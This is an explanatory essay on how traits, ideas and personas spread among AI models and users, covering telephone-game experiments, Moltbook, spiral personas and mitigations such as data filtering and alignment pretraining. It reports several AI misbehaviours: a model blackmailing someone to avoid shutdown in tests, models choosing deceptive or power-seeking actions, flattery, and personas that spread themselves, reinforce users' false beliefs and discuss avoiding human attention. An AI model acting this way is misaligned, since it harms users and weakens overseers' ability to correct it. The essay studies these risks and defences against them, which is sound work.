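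Both results could be right if repeated copying pulls a model toward its own defaults. Yi Ren and colleagues argued in 2024 that training models repeatedly on their own output amplifies biases the models already have. Suppose a model's default score for a trait is 20, and each generation moves a tenth of the way from its predecessor's score toward that default. Ten generations of copying would weaken a trait that starts at 80, bringing it down to about 41, but strengthen one that starts at 5, bringing it up to about 15. The default acts as an attractor, as caution did in Brinkmann's network game, where it gradually erased the algorithm's contribution.

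On this explanation, most of Roe and colleagues' traits faded because they were foreign to the models, while GPT-2's bias grew because it matched a tendency the model already had. Nobody has confirmed this by running both kinds of trait through the same loop. If it is right, imitation is most likely to strengthen traits that models already lean toward, and the growth should slow as those traits approach the models' default level.

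In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also acquire a trait from a related model's output even when the output never mentions that trait. They called this subliminal learning. A developer could therefore delete every text that expresses a political view and still pass on a political leaning.

Subliminal learning explains how a trait could get past a filter, but not how it would grow stronger, since passing on a trait perfectly only preserves its strength. The finding concerns related models, so it applies most directly to a company that trains new models on the output of its older ones, and less clearly to training on AI text from many sources.

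### What this means for each position

Imitation alone seems to make most traits fade or hold steady, although it may strengthen a trait up to a model's own default. A trait keeps growing when something consistently rewards it in the same direction and training builds on earlier gains. This weakens one version of Kulveit's argument, because a harmful idea won't necessarily get stronger just because models learn from one another's text. But his argument doesn't require the idea to get stronger. If a trait can last for 20 generations of AI training without new human examples, it has already begun to lose the dependence on human carriers that he describes. Preferences from people or AI raters could then strengthen it.

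The mathematical results on accumulating data only partly address the worry about losing variety. An archive of older human writing can protect only the variety it already contains. The mathematical models in which fresh human data helps also assume that people keep writing as they did before. If people start to write like AI, new human text will do less to restore the tails of the distribution.

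Laine argues that AI could pass on culture better than people do. That argument looks weaker when models learn from other models' output, because this training loses rare knowledge first, and rare knowledge may be what most needs saving. Keeping the original texts avoids the loss.

Hanson could object that mixing in human data also passes on the norms he thinks have stopped working. But developers can use human text to preserve knowledge while changing a model's behaviour in post-training.

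These findings are most useful to developers, who decide whether a new model starts from its predecessor. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, starting from the original model instead prevented nearly all of the trait's growth. Developers still have to notice the trait first, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

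## Do AI agents evolve a culture or settle where training puts them?

AI agents can pass ideas to one another through messages and files, without retraining. If many agents end up with the same habits, selection may be responsible. Alternatively, their training may incline them all toward those habits, which then act as an attractor. The difference matters for Kulveit's argument because selection can keep producing ideas that spread better than earlier ones, whereas developers could find the habits an attractor leads to by letting a model run for a while.

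### How to tell them apart

Under selection, the outcome depends on inherited differences between variants. Under an attractor, different starting points lead to the same end.

Selection can favour a variant for long only if agents copy it fairly faithfully. Suppose agents retell a story that has a gloomy version and a cheerful one, and other agents pick up the gloomy version 20% more often. If agents retell both faithfully, the gloomy version takes over in any group where some agent starts with it, and never appears in other groups. But if training leads agents to turn the gloomy version into the cheerful one in 30% of retellings, the gloomy version shrinks by at least 16% a round relative to the cheerful one (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84) and dies out despite its advantage. If they change it in only 10% of retellings, it settles at 40% of all the stories.

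Similar endings don't prove that an attractor is at work. Selection can produce the same winner in separate populations, just as it gave sharks and dolphins similar fins. Researchers can separate the two explanations better by changing several things:

| Change | Result if selection is responsible | Result if an attractor is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Start populations with different variants | Each ends with the best of the variants it had | All end alike |
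| Make agents copy at random | The trend stops | The trend continues |
| Use a different model | The result changes if the new model prefers other variants | The end point moves, even with nothing to choose between |

### A telephone game for language models

When each agent in a chain passes one text to one successor, no texts compete, so selection between texts can't cause any steady change. The change must come from how the agents rewrite what they receive. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains like this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave a model a human-written text to rephrase, continue or take inspiration from, then gave the result to a fresh copy of the same model, and continued for 50 steps. They ran 1,800 chains, using six models, three tasks and 20 starting texts, with five runs of each combination.

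At each step, the researchers measured the text's toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), positivity, difficulty and length. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × starting value

Here *s* is the share of any starting difference that survives the 50 steps, and *I* is a constant. These two numbers give the attractor's position and strength:

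position = *I* / (1 − *s*)

strength = 1 − *s*

Positivity, for example, runs from −1 to 1. If *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2, the attractor lies at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A very negative text that starts at −0.8 ends at 0.24 on average, and a very positive one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58. Another 50 steps would bring them to about 0.45 and 0.52.

The researchers found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost nothing. Attractors were also stronger when the task left more freedom, so texts changed most when models continued them and least when models rephrased them. The attractors' positions differed between models. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

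Training helped set these positions. Perez and colleagues compared two models with versions of them that had not been trained to follow instructions. Instruction training moved the attractors toward shorter and more difficult texts and strengthened the pull away from toxicity. Tests of a single answer can miss such effects. In one task, Mistral's first texts were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3 model, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

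However, a strength of 1 means only that the starting value no longer helps to predict the final one. The final values could still differ widely. With both Llama models, final positivity clustered around two values, which a single straight line can't represent. The experiment is good evidence that the starting value stops influencing where a chain ends up, but weaker evidence that all chains end up in the same place.

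### Lighthouses, cathedrals and repetitive lives

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) gives a more visible example, using pictures. One model drew a picture from a description, another described the picture, and the two repeated this for 100 rounds. The study used 100 deliberately varied prompts and ran each at seven levels of randomness. One run started with a prime minister studying plans for a fragile peace deal. The pictures turned into people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room.

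The 700 final descriptions fell into about 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. More randomness made the pictures change more from round to round but led to much the same motifs. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, compared with 0.2% for the choice of image generator.

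Hintze and colleagues call the end points nearly identical, but they include motifs as different as lighthouses and cathedrals. Their results don't show whether the starting prompt influences which motif a run reaches. If prompts about the sea usually led to lighthouses, the loop would preserve a little of the prompt, though it would still lose nearly everything else.

Personas can narrow in a similar way. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight models each generated 40 days of events for the same character. By day 11, at least 90% of the kinds of action in every model's output were repeats. This shows that a persona's life can become repetitive, but with only one character, the experiment can't show that different characters would end up with the same routine.

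A model can also settle into a cycle instead of a single state. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Pro invented a series of personas in a loop centred on happiness, each criticising the one before. The Gardener rejected the Weaver's tapestry because it was dead and could not grow. In one run, the Weaver returned at the 10th, 14th and 19th levels. When the loop centred on improvement, the personas progressed toward mastery, and when it centred on freedom, the model invented none. Where a model settles therefore depends on its instructions as well as its training.

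### When agents or ideas compete

Other experiments select which agents survive. In 2024, Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of AI agents play a game in which a player could give up resources so that another player received twice as much. The highest-scoring half of each generation survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became highly cooperative, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell in between.

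The rules were the same for every model, so the gap between models suggests that training limited what selection could achieve. But groups using the same model also varied from run to run. Selection could explain this variation if some groups happened to start with better strategies, but an attractor alone would not. All three models are now out of date, so their ranking is mainly of historical interest.

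In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that cause agents to pass them on. They used artificial selection to find ideas that spread well, then followed some through chains of up to ten agents.

Some ideas kept spreading just as well even as they lost their original content. One began as a call for AI rights but kept only the notion of a chain of minds that treat one another as real. Another began as praise for American dominance and became a note about the computer systems the agents ran on. Agents retold the ideas in their own words, often in a form that suited them better, and mixed them with their standard instructions to be helpful.

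Both selection and attractors shaped the ideas here. An idea dropped out of the chain if it stopped prompting agents to pass it on, and each retelling could pull the rest of its content toward what the agents would normally say. Content survived best when agents copied it word for word, which fits the example of the gloomy story. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, although some models adopted them.

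This makes it harder for an agent culture to develop an elaborate ideology by accident, but an idea that has lost its original message can still do harm by distracting agents from their work.

### Moltbook

Moltbook has a much larger population, and no researcher decides who copies whom. It is a website similar to Reddit that opened in January 2026, where AI agents post, comment and vote. A person sets up an agent, which then downloads the site's instructions every 30 minutes and follows them.

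Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. The agents rarely held conversations. More than 91% of those that wrote posts never returned to their own threads, and nearly 86% of threads had no replies to other replies. Only 3.3% of interactions went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on sites for people.

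Agents could still learn from one another by reading. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) checked whether an agent's later posts became more like its own most popular posts, and found no more movement toward them than when they shuffled the votes at random. They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the one it had commented on. Cultural selection can't happen if agents don't take up variants from one another.

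Moltbook doesn't look like a telephone game either. Individual posts remained varied. The average meaning of each day's posts settled within days, but this is weak evidence of an attractor, because an average of tens of thousands of posts will barely move from day to day even if nothing is pulling the posts toward one meaning. Every agent in a telephone-game chain used the same model and had the same task, whereas agents on Moltbook have different owners and often different models and instructions, so they have less reason to converge.

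Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied the activity of 148,000 agents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on outsiders. Both findings could be right if an agent adapts to the community it is posting in but returns to its usual habits elsewhere. An experiment could help settle this by giving random posts extra upvotes and checking whether the agents that wrote them changed their behaviour. Researchers did something similar on a site for people, where one extra upvote made later upvotes 32% more likely.

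Shared instructions can also make agents behave alike, even without selection or an attractor. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to Moltbook's instructions. New limits on posting had an immediate effect, and a redesign in March halved the number of daily posts. But agents ignored advice to vote for good posts until the site made voting a step in their checklist. A researcher who saw only the posts might have mistaken this change in behavior for a new custom.

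People affect Moltbook too. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that owners often prompt their agents to post. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that Moltbook shares many statistical patterns with human communities, such as how activity and popularity are distributed. Those patterns don't show whether the agents learned anything from each other.

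Agents can exchange information while working on a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had shared messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

### The spiral personas

The most discussed case of AI culture outside the laboratory involved both people and chatbots. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) described chatbot personas that seemed to persuade users to help create more like them. She called them spiral personas because they often wrote about spirals, which stood for unity, self-awareness and growth.

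Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts by hand, mainly on Reddit. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise in April, mostly among people using GPT-4o. Users typically announced that their AI had "awakened", then posted manifestos and poems it had written. Many shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", records meant to restore a particular persona. Some users published material so that future models would learn from it. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI temporarily withdrew GPT-4o.

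The effects on users varied greatly. Lopez thought many cases were fairly benign and psychosis was the exception, but she considered most relationships parasitic because the personas reinforced false beliefs. People who used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness or were interested in mysticism seemed most susceptible.

Her post is good evidence that the pattern existed, but it can't show how common it was, because she had no comparison group. She also recognised the personas partly by their themes and symbols, so she was more likely to miss personas that spread in the same way but had other themes. Her cases may therefore look more alike than a representative sample would.

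A commenter on Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the comparison with parasites neglects what users believe. The commenter argued that people who post an AI's messages because they think a suffering mind needs their help are acting out of misguided altruism, and compared Lopez's approach to explaining how Christianity spreads without mentioning what Christians believe. Another commenter replied that claims of AI suffering could spread equally well whether or not they were true. Both points are compatible with selection, since a claim can spread because people believe it. If the objection is right, users who stop believing should stop posting. Lopez reports that people most often recovered after the AI told them a lie that was too obvious.

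### Do seeds carry a persona or just release it?

Another interpretation is that the prompts users shared contained very little of the persona and only triggered a tendency already in the model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes the hypothesis that models have stable regions of behaviour that correspond to different personas. A spiral persona might be one such region, which many different conversations could reach.

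Some of Lopez's own observations support this. Users were upset to find that strangers had posted what they considered their own discoveries, which suggests that the same themes arose independently. When she tried a few seeds on a newer model, ChatGPT 5, a persona of the right kind appeared about half the time. But measuring the seeds' effect would require knowing how often such personas appear without them. A rise from 5% to 50% would show that a seed is an effective trigger, though not that it passes on anything specific.

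Researchers could test this by giving the same model many different seeds. If each resulting persona resembled its own seed more than the other seeds, the seeds would be passing on inherited differences. If all the seeds produced much the same persona, they would be triggering an attractor.

Selection could still improve the seeds, even if the persona they trigger always stayed the same. Suppose one seed works 50% of the time and another 60%, and people repost a seed only when it works. If the two start out equally common, the better seed gains 20% on the other each round and is about six times as common after ten rounds.

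AI systems can also pass on content that no attractor would produce. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how academics invented an eye disease in 2024 and wrote two obviously bogus papers about it. Language models later told people seeking medical information that the disease was real. The models can't have arrived at that particular disease through a general tendency, so the details must have come from the papers or from something based on them.

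A 2026 experiment found that an "awakened" persona could also carry over to other models, including one with a different design, closely enough that the original couldn't reliably tell its own answers from a copy's. This counts against the idea that such personas are specific to one model. But the transfer had deliberate help, so the experiment doesn't show how much a prompt on Reddit passes on.

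### Four routes and the harm each can bear

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas argues that if something does evolve here, it is a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models. He identifies this pattern as the replicator, the thing that copies itself, and the persona as its symptom, much as a cough is a symptom of a virus. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it spread at users' expense. A persona that seemed to suffer, or really did, might even help the pattern spread by winning sympathy.

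Douglas applies the trade-off between harm and spread to four routes:

| Route | What the pattern needs from people | Harm it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | The user keeps coming back | Low, and the relationship may benefit both sides |
| A user who promotes it online | The user stays well enough to post | Higher, though visible illness may put others off or attract attention |
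| Text that enters training data | Someone uploads the text once | Very high |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No limit from harm to people |

He expects patterns to specialise, because what works on one route may work badly on another. A persona that makes someone publish constantly would probably do more damage than one that keeps them company in private. But he thinks it is unclear whether patterns that pass only between AI systems would become harmful to people.

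Seeds could also go through many more generations of selection when users repost them than when they spread through training data. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o about 18 weeks after the rise in April 2025. If a seed took a week to reach a new user who reposted it, 18 generations could pass in that time. A version with a 10% advantage in each generation would grow about 5.6-fold relative to its rivals. Training a new model takes so long that the route through training data could have completed one generation at most.

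### What became of Douglas's predictions

Douglas first predicted that distinct strains would emerge within about a year. Some would maintain long relationships, for example, while others burned out quickly, and different strains would suit different websites and kinds of people. He wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection, though if the affected population stayed small, strains might not have had enough generations to separate.

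Late 2026 has arrived, but nobody seems to have published measurements that would settle the question. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* still calls the spiral the central image in communities interested in AI sentience, which would suggest uniformity, but it cites Lopez's 2025 post for this and offers no new count. A better test would be to collect personas from private relationships, public forums and exchanges between AI systems, then ask people to guess each persona's source from its behaviour alone. If they guessed no better than chance, Douglas's strains probably don't exist.

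Douglas's second prediction was that features which help a pattern spread, such as seeking continuity and arguing for AI rights, would become common, while decorative features such as spirals would change more freely. In experiments on mind viruses, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that themes of consciousness and persistence kept appearing in ideas that spread well, largely regardless of what the ideas were about. This fits the first half of the prediction. But the same vocabulary of resonance, mirrors and echoes also kept returning, whereas Douglas had expected style to be less stable. He did allow that some apparently decorative features might be useful.

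Those results don't clearly favour selection, either. A language model wrote the new versions of each idea, and it may associate spreading an ideology with mystical language. Papadopoulos and colleagues raise a similar possibility, and note that the themes don't seem strictly necessary for spread. Comparing the successful ideas with versions the same model wrote before any selection would show how much selection added.

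Douglas also predicted that if companies suppressed these personas, subtler ones would appear within months. Lopez had already seen coded messages and discussions of how to avoid human attention in 2025, but these don't show that suppression caused the secrecy. There appears to be no published comparison of personas from before and after a company began to filter them. The decline in visible cases could mean either that suppression worked or that the surviving personas became harder to recognise, since a search for spirals and alchemical symbols would miss the subtler ones Douglas predicted.

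Finally, he expected more very mild cases of harm, continued severe ones and fewer in between. He was least sure of this, and public posts are a poor way to check it. Suppose 1,000 people have mild cases and 50 have severe ones, and that 1% of the mild cases and 60% of the severe ones become public. An observer would find 10 mild cases and 30 severe ones, and might conclude that three quarters were severe when the true share was about 5%. Researchers would need to survey chatbot users, including those who never post about their AI, and no such survey seems to have been published.

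## What can be designed, and what each remedy costs

Developers can act before anyone knows how much of AI culture comes from selection. They can control which texts a model learns from, how much models differ from one another, what makes a model gain users, and which examples of good conduct its training includes. All these remedies have drawbacks, and some work against each other.

### Screening what models read

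Labels on AI-written text would let developers leave it out of later training sets. Suppose AI wrote 30% of the new text on the web, and labels identify four fifths of that AI text. Removing the labelled text lowers the AI share to about 8%. If the minimum error grows with the square of that share, as in *Strong Model Collapse*, the removal cuts the error to about a fourteenth. But labels have to survive copying, and people who run public models on their own computers could leave them off. People and AI also write many texts together. Labelling everything that AI has polished would expose people who use it to write in a second language or to avoid prejudice against their dialect.

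Developers can also keep an archive of human writing, since even a small share of real data in training prevents the most severe model collapse. Storing the archive is cheap, but it goes out of date and preserves the prejudices of its time. New human writing costs more, because someone may have to pay people to write without AI and then check that they did.

A filter can remove known harmful patterns, whoever wrote them. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas recommends removing spiral material from training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a much broader filter. They trained small language models from scratch with and without most discussion of AI. Filtering it out meant replacing 9.3% of the documents in the main training set. They gave the models situations with two possible actions, one acceptable and one that would help an AI gain power, deceive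 people or avoid being shut down. On questions based on articles about AI safety, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and the one trained on filtered data chose it 31% of the time.

The filter removed serious warnings about AI along with stories about evil machines, so the filtered model had little information about the situations in which it had to choose. Filters also miss traits that pass between related models through text that never mentions those traits. Douglas expects filtering to favour personas that the filter doesn't recognise.

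### Starting again from a clean model

Developers can retrain from the original model instead of repeatedly updating the latest one. This prevented most of the growth in traits that Roe and colleagues saw. It also means developers don't have to rely on later training to remove a fault, which can leave part of the fault in place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that had learned to misbehave from examples of insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it gave almost no harmful answers in standard tests, but it still sometimes gave harmful answers to two of the eight test questions when its instructions resembled those in the coding examples.

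Restarting would be a poor remedy if it made models worse at learning people's current values. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared restarting with continual updating by training models on preferences that changed from century to century. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, restarting scored higher in five of six comparisons. With direct preference optimisation, continual updating scored higher in all six, but never by more than 3%.

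A developer who restarts from the original model has to pay for the same training again and may lose earlier improvements. The restart also brings back any fault the original model had.

### Keeping models and people different

Using several independent models would make it less likely that everyone relies on the same mistake. If each of three models has a 5% chance of a particular fault, and the chances are independent, all three have it only once in 8,000 cases. But models that learn from the same web pages aren't independent. If there is a 4% chance that shared text gives all three the fault, using three models instead of one barely helps. Independence requires different data and developers, which is expensive. More variety also leaves more differences for selection to act on, so the most flattering of ten models could win most of the users.

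Zhong and colleagues favour tools that leave the main work to people. A writing assistant, for example, could ask questions and comment on a draft without writing one. The benefit has so far appeared only in their simulations, but users would lose help immediately, which would matter most to people who find writing hard. A company that sold only such an assistant would probably lose customers to one whose product wrote the whole essay. Schools and employers could adopt this remedy more easily because they can set one rule for everyone.

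Boundaries between groups can also preserve variety, and this idea has some historical support beyond the simulations. Vallinder cites historians who partly credit the Industrial Revolution to Europe's division into rival states. A thinker persecuted by one ruler could move to another country. But thinkers also shared Latin and wrote to one another across borders, so a good idea could reach the whole continent.

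Stricter boundaries would have cut people off from their teachers. Vallinder also describes an experiment in which ten successive groups of five people attempted an unfamiliar task. People who could learn from all five members of the previous group did significantly better than those who could learn from only one. Organisations that want variety could therefore let teams choose their own AI tools and methods, but have them share their results.

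### Changing what succeeds

If a company runs more copies of whichever AI agent wins the most customers, it selects for persuasion. It could instead run more copies of agents whose work passes an independent check, such as code that runs correctly or a diagnosis that later tests confirm. This is harder for companionship or moral advice, where results are less easy to check. A company that stopped rewarding persuasion might lose users to rivals that still reward it, so this remedy may need an industry-wide rule.

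Measuring long-term benefit avoids some of the problems with immediate approval, but it takes more time and more people. Suppose 80% of users approve of a flattering assistant's answers and 60% approve of a frank one's. Three months later, 50% of the first group and 55% of the second say the advice helped them. A company needs about 80 users of each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in approval, but about 1,560 of each for the same chance of detecting the difference in reported benefit. It would also have to keep in touch with people who stopped using the assistant, because they may include those it harmed most.

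Douglas hopes that developers can favour personas that are good for their users, so that these outcompete exploitative ones. He warns that judging a persona by how kind it seems won't be enough. Developers could also limit memory or make models less willing to adopt personas that users define, which would weaken the conditions in which spiral personas seemed to flourish. But many customers want an assistant that remembers them, and Douglas thinks it would be sad to remove all personality from AI.

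He also suspects that training models to deny having a persona could backfire. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that if a model has learned to portray its assistant as a humanlike character, training the assistant to deny having emotions may teach the model that this character hides things.

### Good role models in the training data

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that a language model first learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Because the model learns that this assistant is an AI, it draws on portrayals of AIs in its training data, including villains such as HAL 9000. In one test, researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with a phrase about hiding a goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a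 goal familiar from stories about AI taking over the world.

They therefore recommend adding stories and other descriptions of AIs behaving well. These matter most for traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains.

Tice and colleagues tested this remedy alongside filtering. They added documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AIs considered a harmful action and chose a better one. The rate of harmful choices fell from 45% to 9%, a much larger drop than filtering achieved. It also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. After the same post-training and with instructions to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

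Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training, so a developer wouldn't have to rebuild a model from scratch. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points. But the models were small and only had to choose between two written options, which is easier than behaving well during a long task.

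A later test by Anthropic came closer to real use. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They trained the model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the researchers report that such gains persisted through later reinforcement learning.

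They also found that reasons mattered more than examples of the right action. Training on refusals in situations much like the tests lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user on an ethical problem worked just as well and used about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of test-like examples.

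An outside test, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It tested how models chose ships for trading voyages. The models first read a large collection of documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules even when doing so cost more. They then trained on 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. If 164 of the training examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

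The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, the final examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two rules 53% of the time with the documents about the charter and 19% without them. For a different model, the rates were 37% and 26%.

These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic wanted its later training to support the constitution, while Baines and colleagues deliberately used examples that were ambiguous or contradicted the charter. They acknowledge that AI companies may use better methods. Good role models seem to help most when later training rewards the same conduct, so they can't make up for training on user ratings that reward something else.

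AI can now do some of this corrective work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct known faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions and brought the model's scores close to those of the finished version. This makes correction easier, but it also lets one AI shape another's values, and the AI being corrected could inherit faults that nobody tested for. Correcting one fault can also make another worse, according to the paper.

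### Vallinder's case against early lock-in

A developer that had produced good values might want to make them permanent. Vallinder summarises an argument by Finnveden and others that very advanced AI could make this possible for whole societies. Computers can store exact copies of a set of goals in many places, and AI doesn't grow old and die as rulers do. A government whose soldiers and officials were machines would also have less to fear from a revolt.

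Vallinder argues against locking in values early, even by democratic means. A fixed feature of society no longer faces the competition that might improve it, and what works best now may not suit later conditions. Almost every past era also held some values that we now find defective or horrifying, and future generations will probably think the same of some of ours.

He would lock in only features that prevent further lock-in and help people find better arrangements. He draws on Will MacAskill's suggestions of free speech, fairly free migration and rules that stop any one country from dominating the rest. He accepts that deliberate design may one day work better than cultural evolution, but warns against assuming too soon that it does.

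This is a good argument against fixing everything, but openness is risky too. Competition improves values only if better ones tend to win, and Kulveit and Hanson both describe cases in which they don't. Unlimited messaging between AI agents also differs from free speech between people because it could spread a harmful variant in minutes.

For AI, the closest equivalent to Vallinder's proposal would be to permanently preserve people's ability to inspect, retrain and switch off a model, while leaving most of its other values open to change. But people could also use that ability to corrupt the model. In the shipping experiment, 164 examples were enough to overturn what a model had learned from a huge collection of documents. A developer could therefore correct a mistake with few examples, but a small set of wrong examples could also undo good training.

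### Should a firm update its assistant every week?

Suppose a firm's assistant has a million conversations a week. In 1,000 of them, it plays down a woman's description of pain, a habit it learned from older medical writing. The firm could leave the model unchanged for a year, or it could train the model every week on users' ratings, each time starting from the previous week's version.

Weekly training removes the original fault after two weeks, because the women affected give the faulty answers low ratings. But users also give flattery high ratings. In the first week, 100 people act on harmful praise, and that number rises by 100 each week.

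A third policy is to retrain the original model once a quarter, with one round of training as strong as a weekly update. The first fault then lasts 13 weeks, but from then on flattery stays at 100 harmful conversations a week.

| Policy | Harmful conversations after 13 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 13,000 | 52,000 |
| Update the latest version weekly | 11,100 | 139,800 |
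| Retrain the original quarterly | 13,000 | 16,900 |

If the firm reviewed its policy after three months, it would conclude that weekly updates were working best, but from the 17th week they do more harm overall than leaving the model alone.

Retraining from the original does best here partly because users noticed the first fault. If each woman saw only her own conversation and thought the answer was normal, her rating wouldn't reveal the problem, and the fault would survive under all three policies. To find it, someone would have to compare the answers the assistant gave to men and women who described the same pain. The firm would do better to investigate low ratings as complaints than to use all ratings as rewards. After each update, it should also test how the assistant behaves, since a model can endorse a rule in conversation and still break it in practice.

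The firm also cannot use the same original model forever, because medical knowledge and moral standards change. If it chooses a replacement only after outside tests and a review of long-term effects, harmful changes are less likely to build up, but people will have to live with some known faults for longer.

### Training AI to follow moral change

Some researchers hope that AI could learn how values change, so that developers wouldn't have to choose between keeping values fixed and following users' latest preferences. Qiu and colleagues call this "progress alignment". They trained 18 language models, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, on texts from that century to stand in for people of the time. In three separate tasks, an AI had to follow the values of each century as they changed, anticipate those of later centuries, or interact with the simulated people while each influenced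 the other.

One method trained the AI on the current century's preferences. Another projected recent trends forward. For example, if support for a practice fell from 70% to 60% over a century, a straight-line projection would put it at 50% a century later.

Neither method was clearly better. A method that only followed current values scored highest at anticipating later ones, while projecting trends two centuries ahead scored highest when the AI and the simulated people influenced each other. In some tests, projection damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. The researchers call the results exploratory, and found that their models of past centuries reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

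The goal is also a problem, because an AI scores higher on the tasks that measure progress the closer it is to later values, whether or not those values are better. If Hanson is right that modern norms are drifting away from what keeps a society going, an AI that anticipated the trend would speed up the decline. An AI could also make its own prediction come true by persuading people that a change was inevitable. It would need some way to tell moral progress from mere change, and historical texts alone can't provide one.

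### Where the advice conflicts

The following advice fits each position, although its supporters haven't necessarily proposed all of it:

| Position | Developer | Regulator | User | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could spread culture that harms people | Limit what agents can pass to one another | Require records of agents' messages and memories | Don't repost prompts designed to spread | Hanson wants AI cultures to compete |
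| AI would inherit a fault in human culture | Let AIs' norms vary and face the market | Don't tie AIs to today's human values | Insure against losing wages to AI | Kulveit fears what competition would favour |
| Reliance on AI reduces variety | Build tools that leave the main work to people | Support independent models and archives | Write a draft before asking AI | Copying the best AI everywhere removes variety |
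| AI could pass on culture better than people | Copy the best system and have it teach | Pay for independent tests of what it teaches | Learn from AI, then check | Separate groups and models slow the spread of good methods |
| Developers control what AI carries | Test for bad traits and withdraw models that have them | Investigate failures as aviation regulators do | Report faults and leave bad products | Hanson thinks too much control stops values from adapting |

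One compromise between copying the best system and preserving variety is to use the best system for most work and others for the rest. Suppose a group of hospitals has one AI that reads scans correctly 95% of the time and several others that manage 93%. If the group uses the best one for 90% of scans and the others for the rest, it makes two more errors per 1,000 scans than it would using only the best. In return, it preserves the alternatives and has a better chance of noticing when one overtakes the leader. Whether that is worth the extra errors depends on how serious they are and whether doctors catch them.

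The conflict between Hanson and Kulveit is harder to settle. A regulator could let AI firms compete over how they organise work while setting fixed rules for how they treat people. But some of those rules, such as a duty to share income with people, would reduce profits, so firms would have a reason to evade them. Hanson's remedy needs competition strong enough to remove costly norms, but people's safety may depend on keeping some of those norms.
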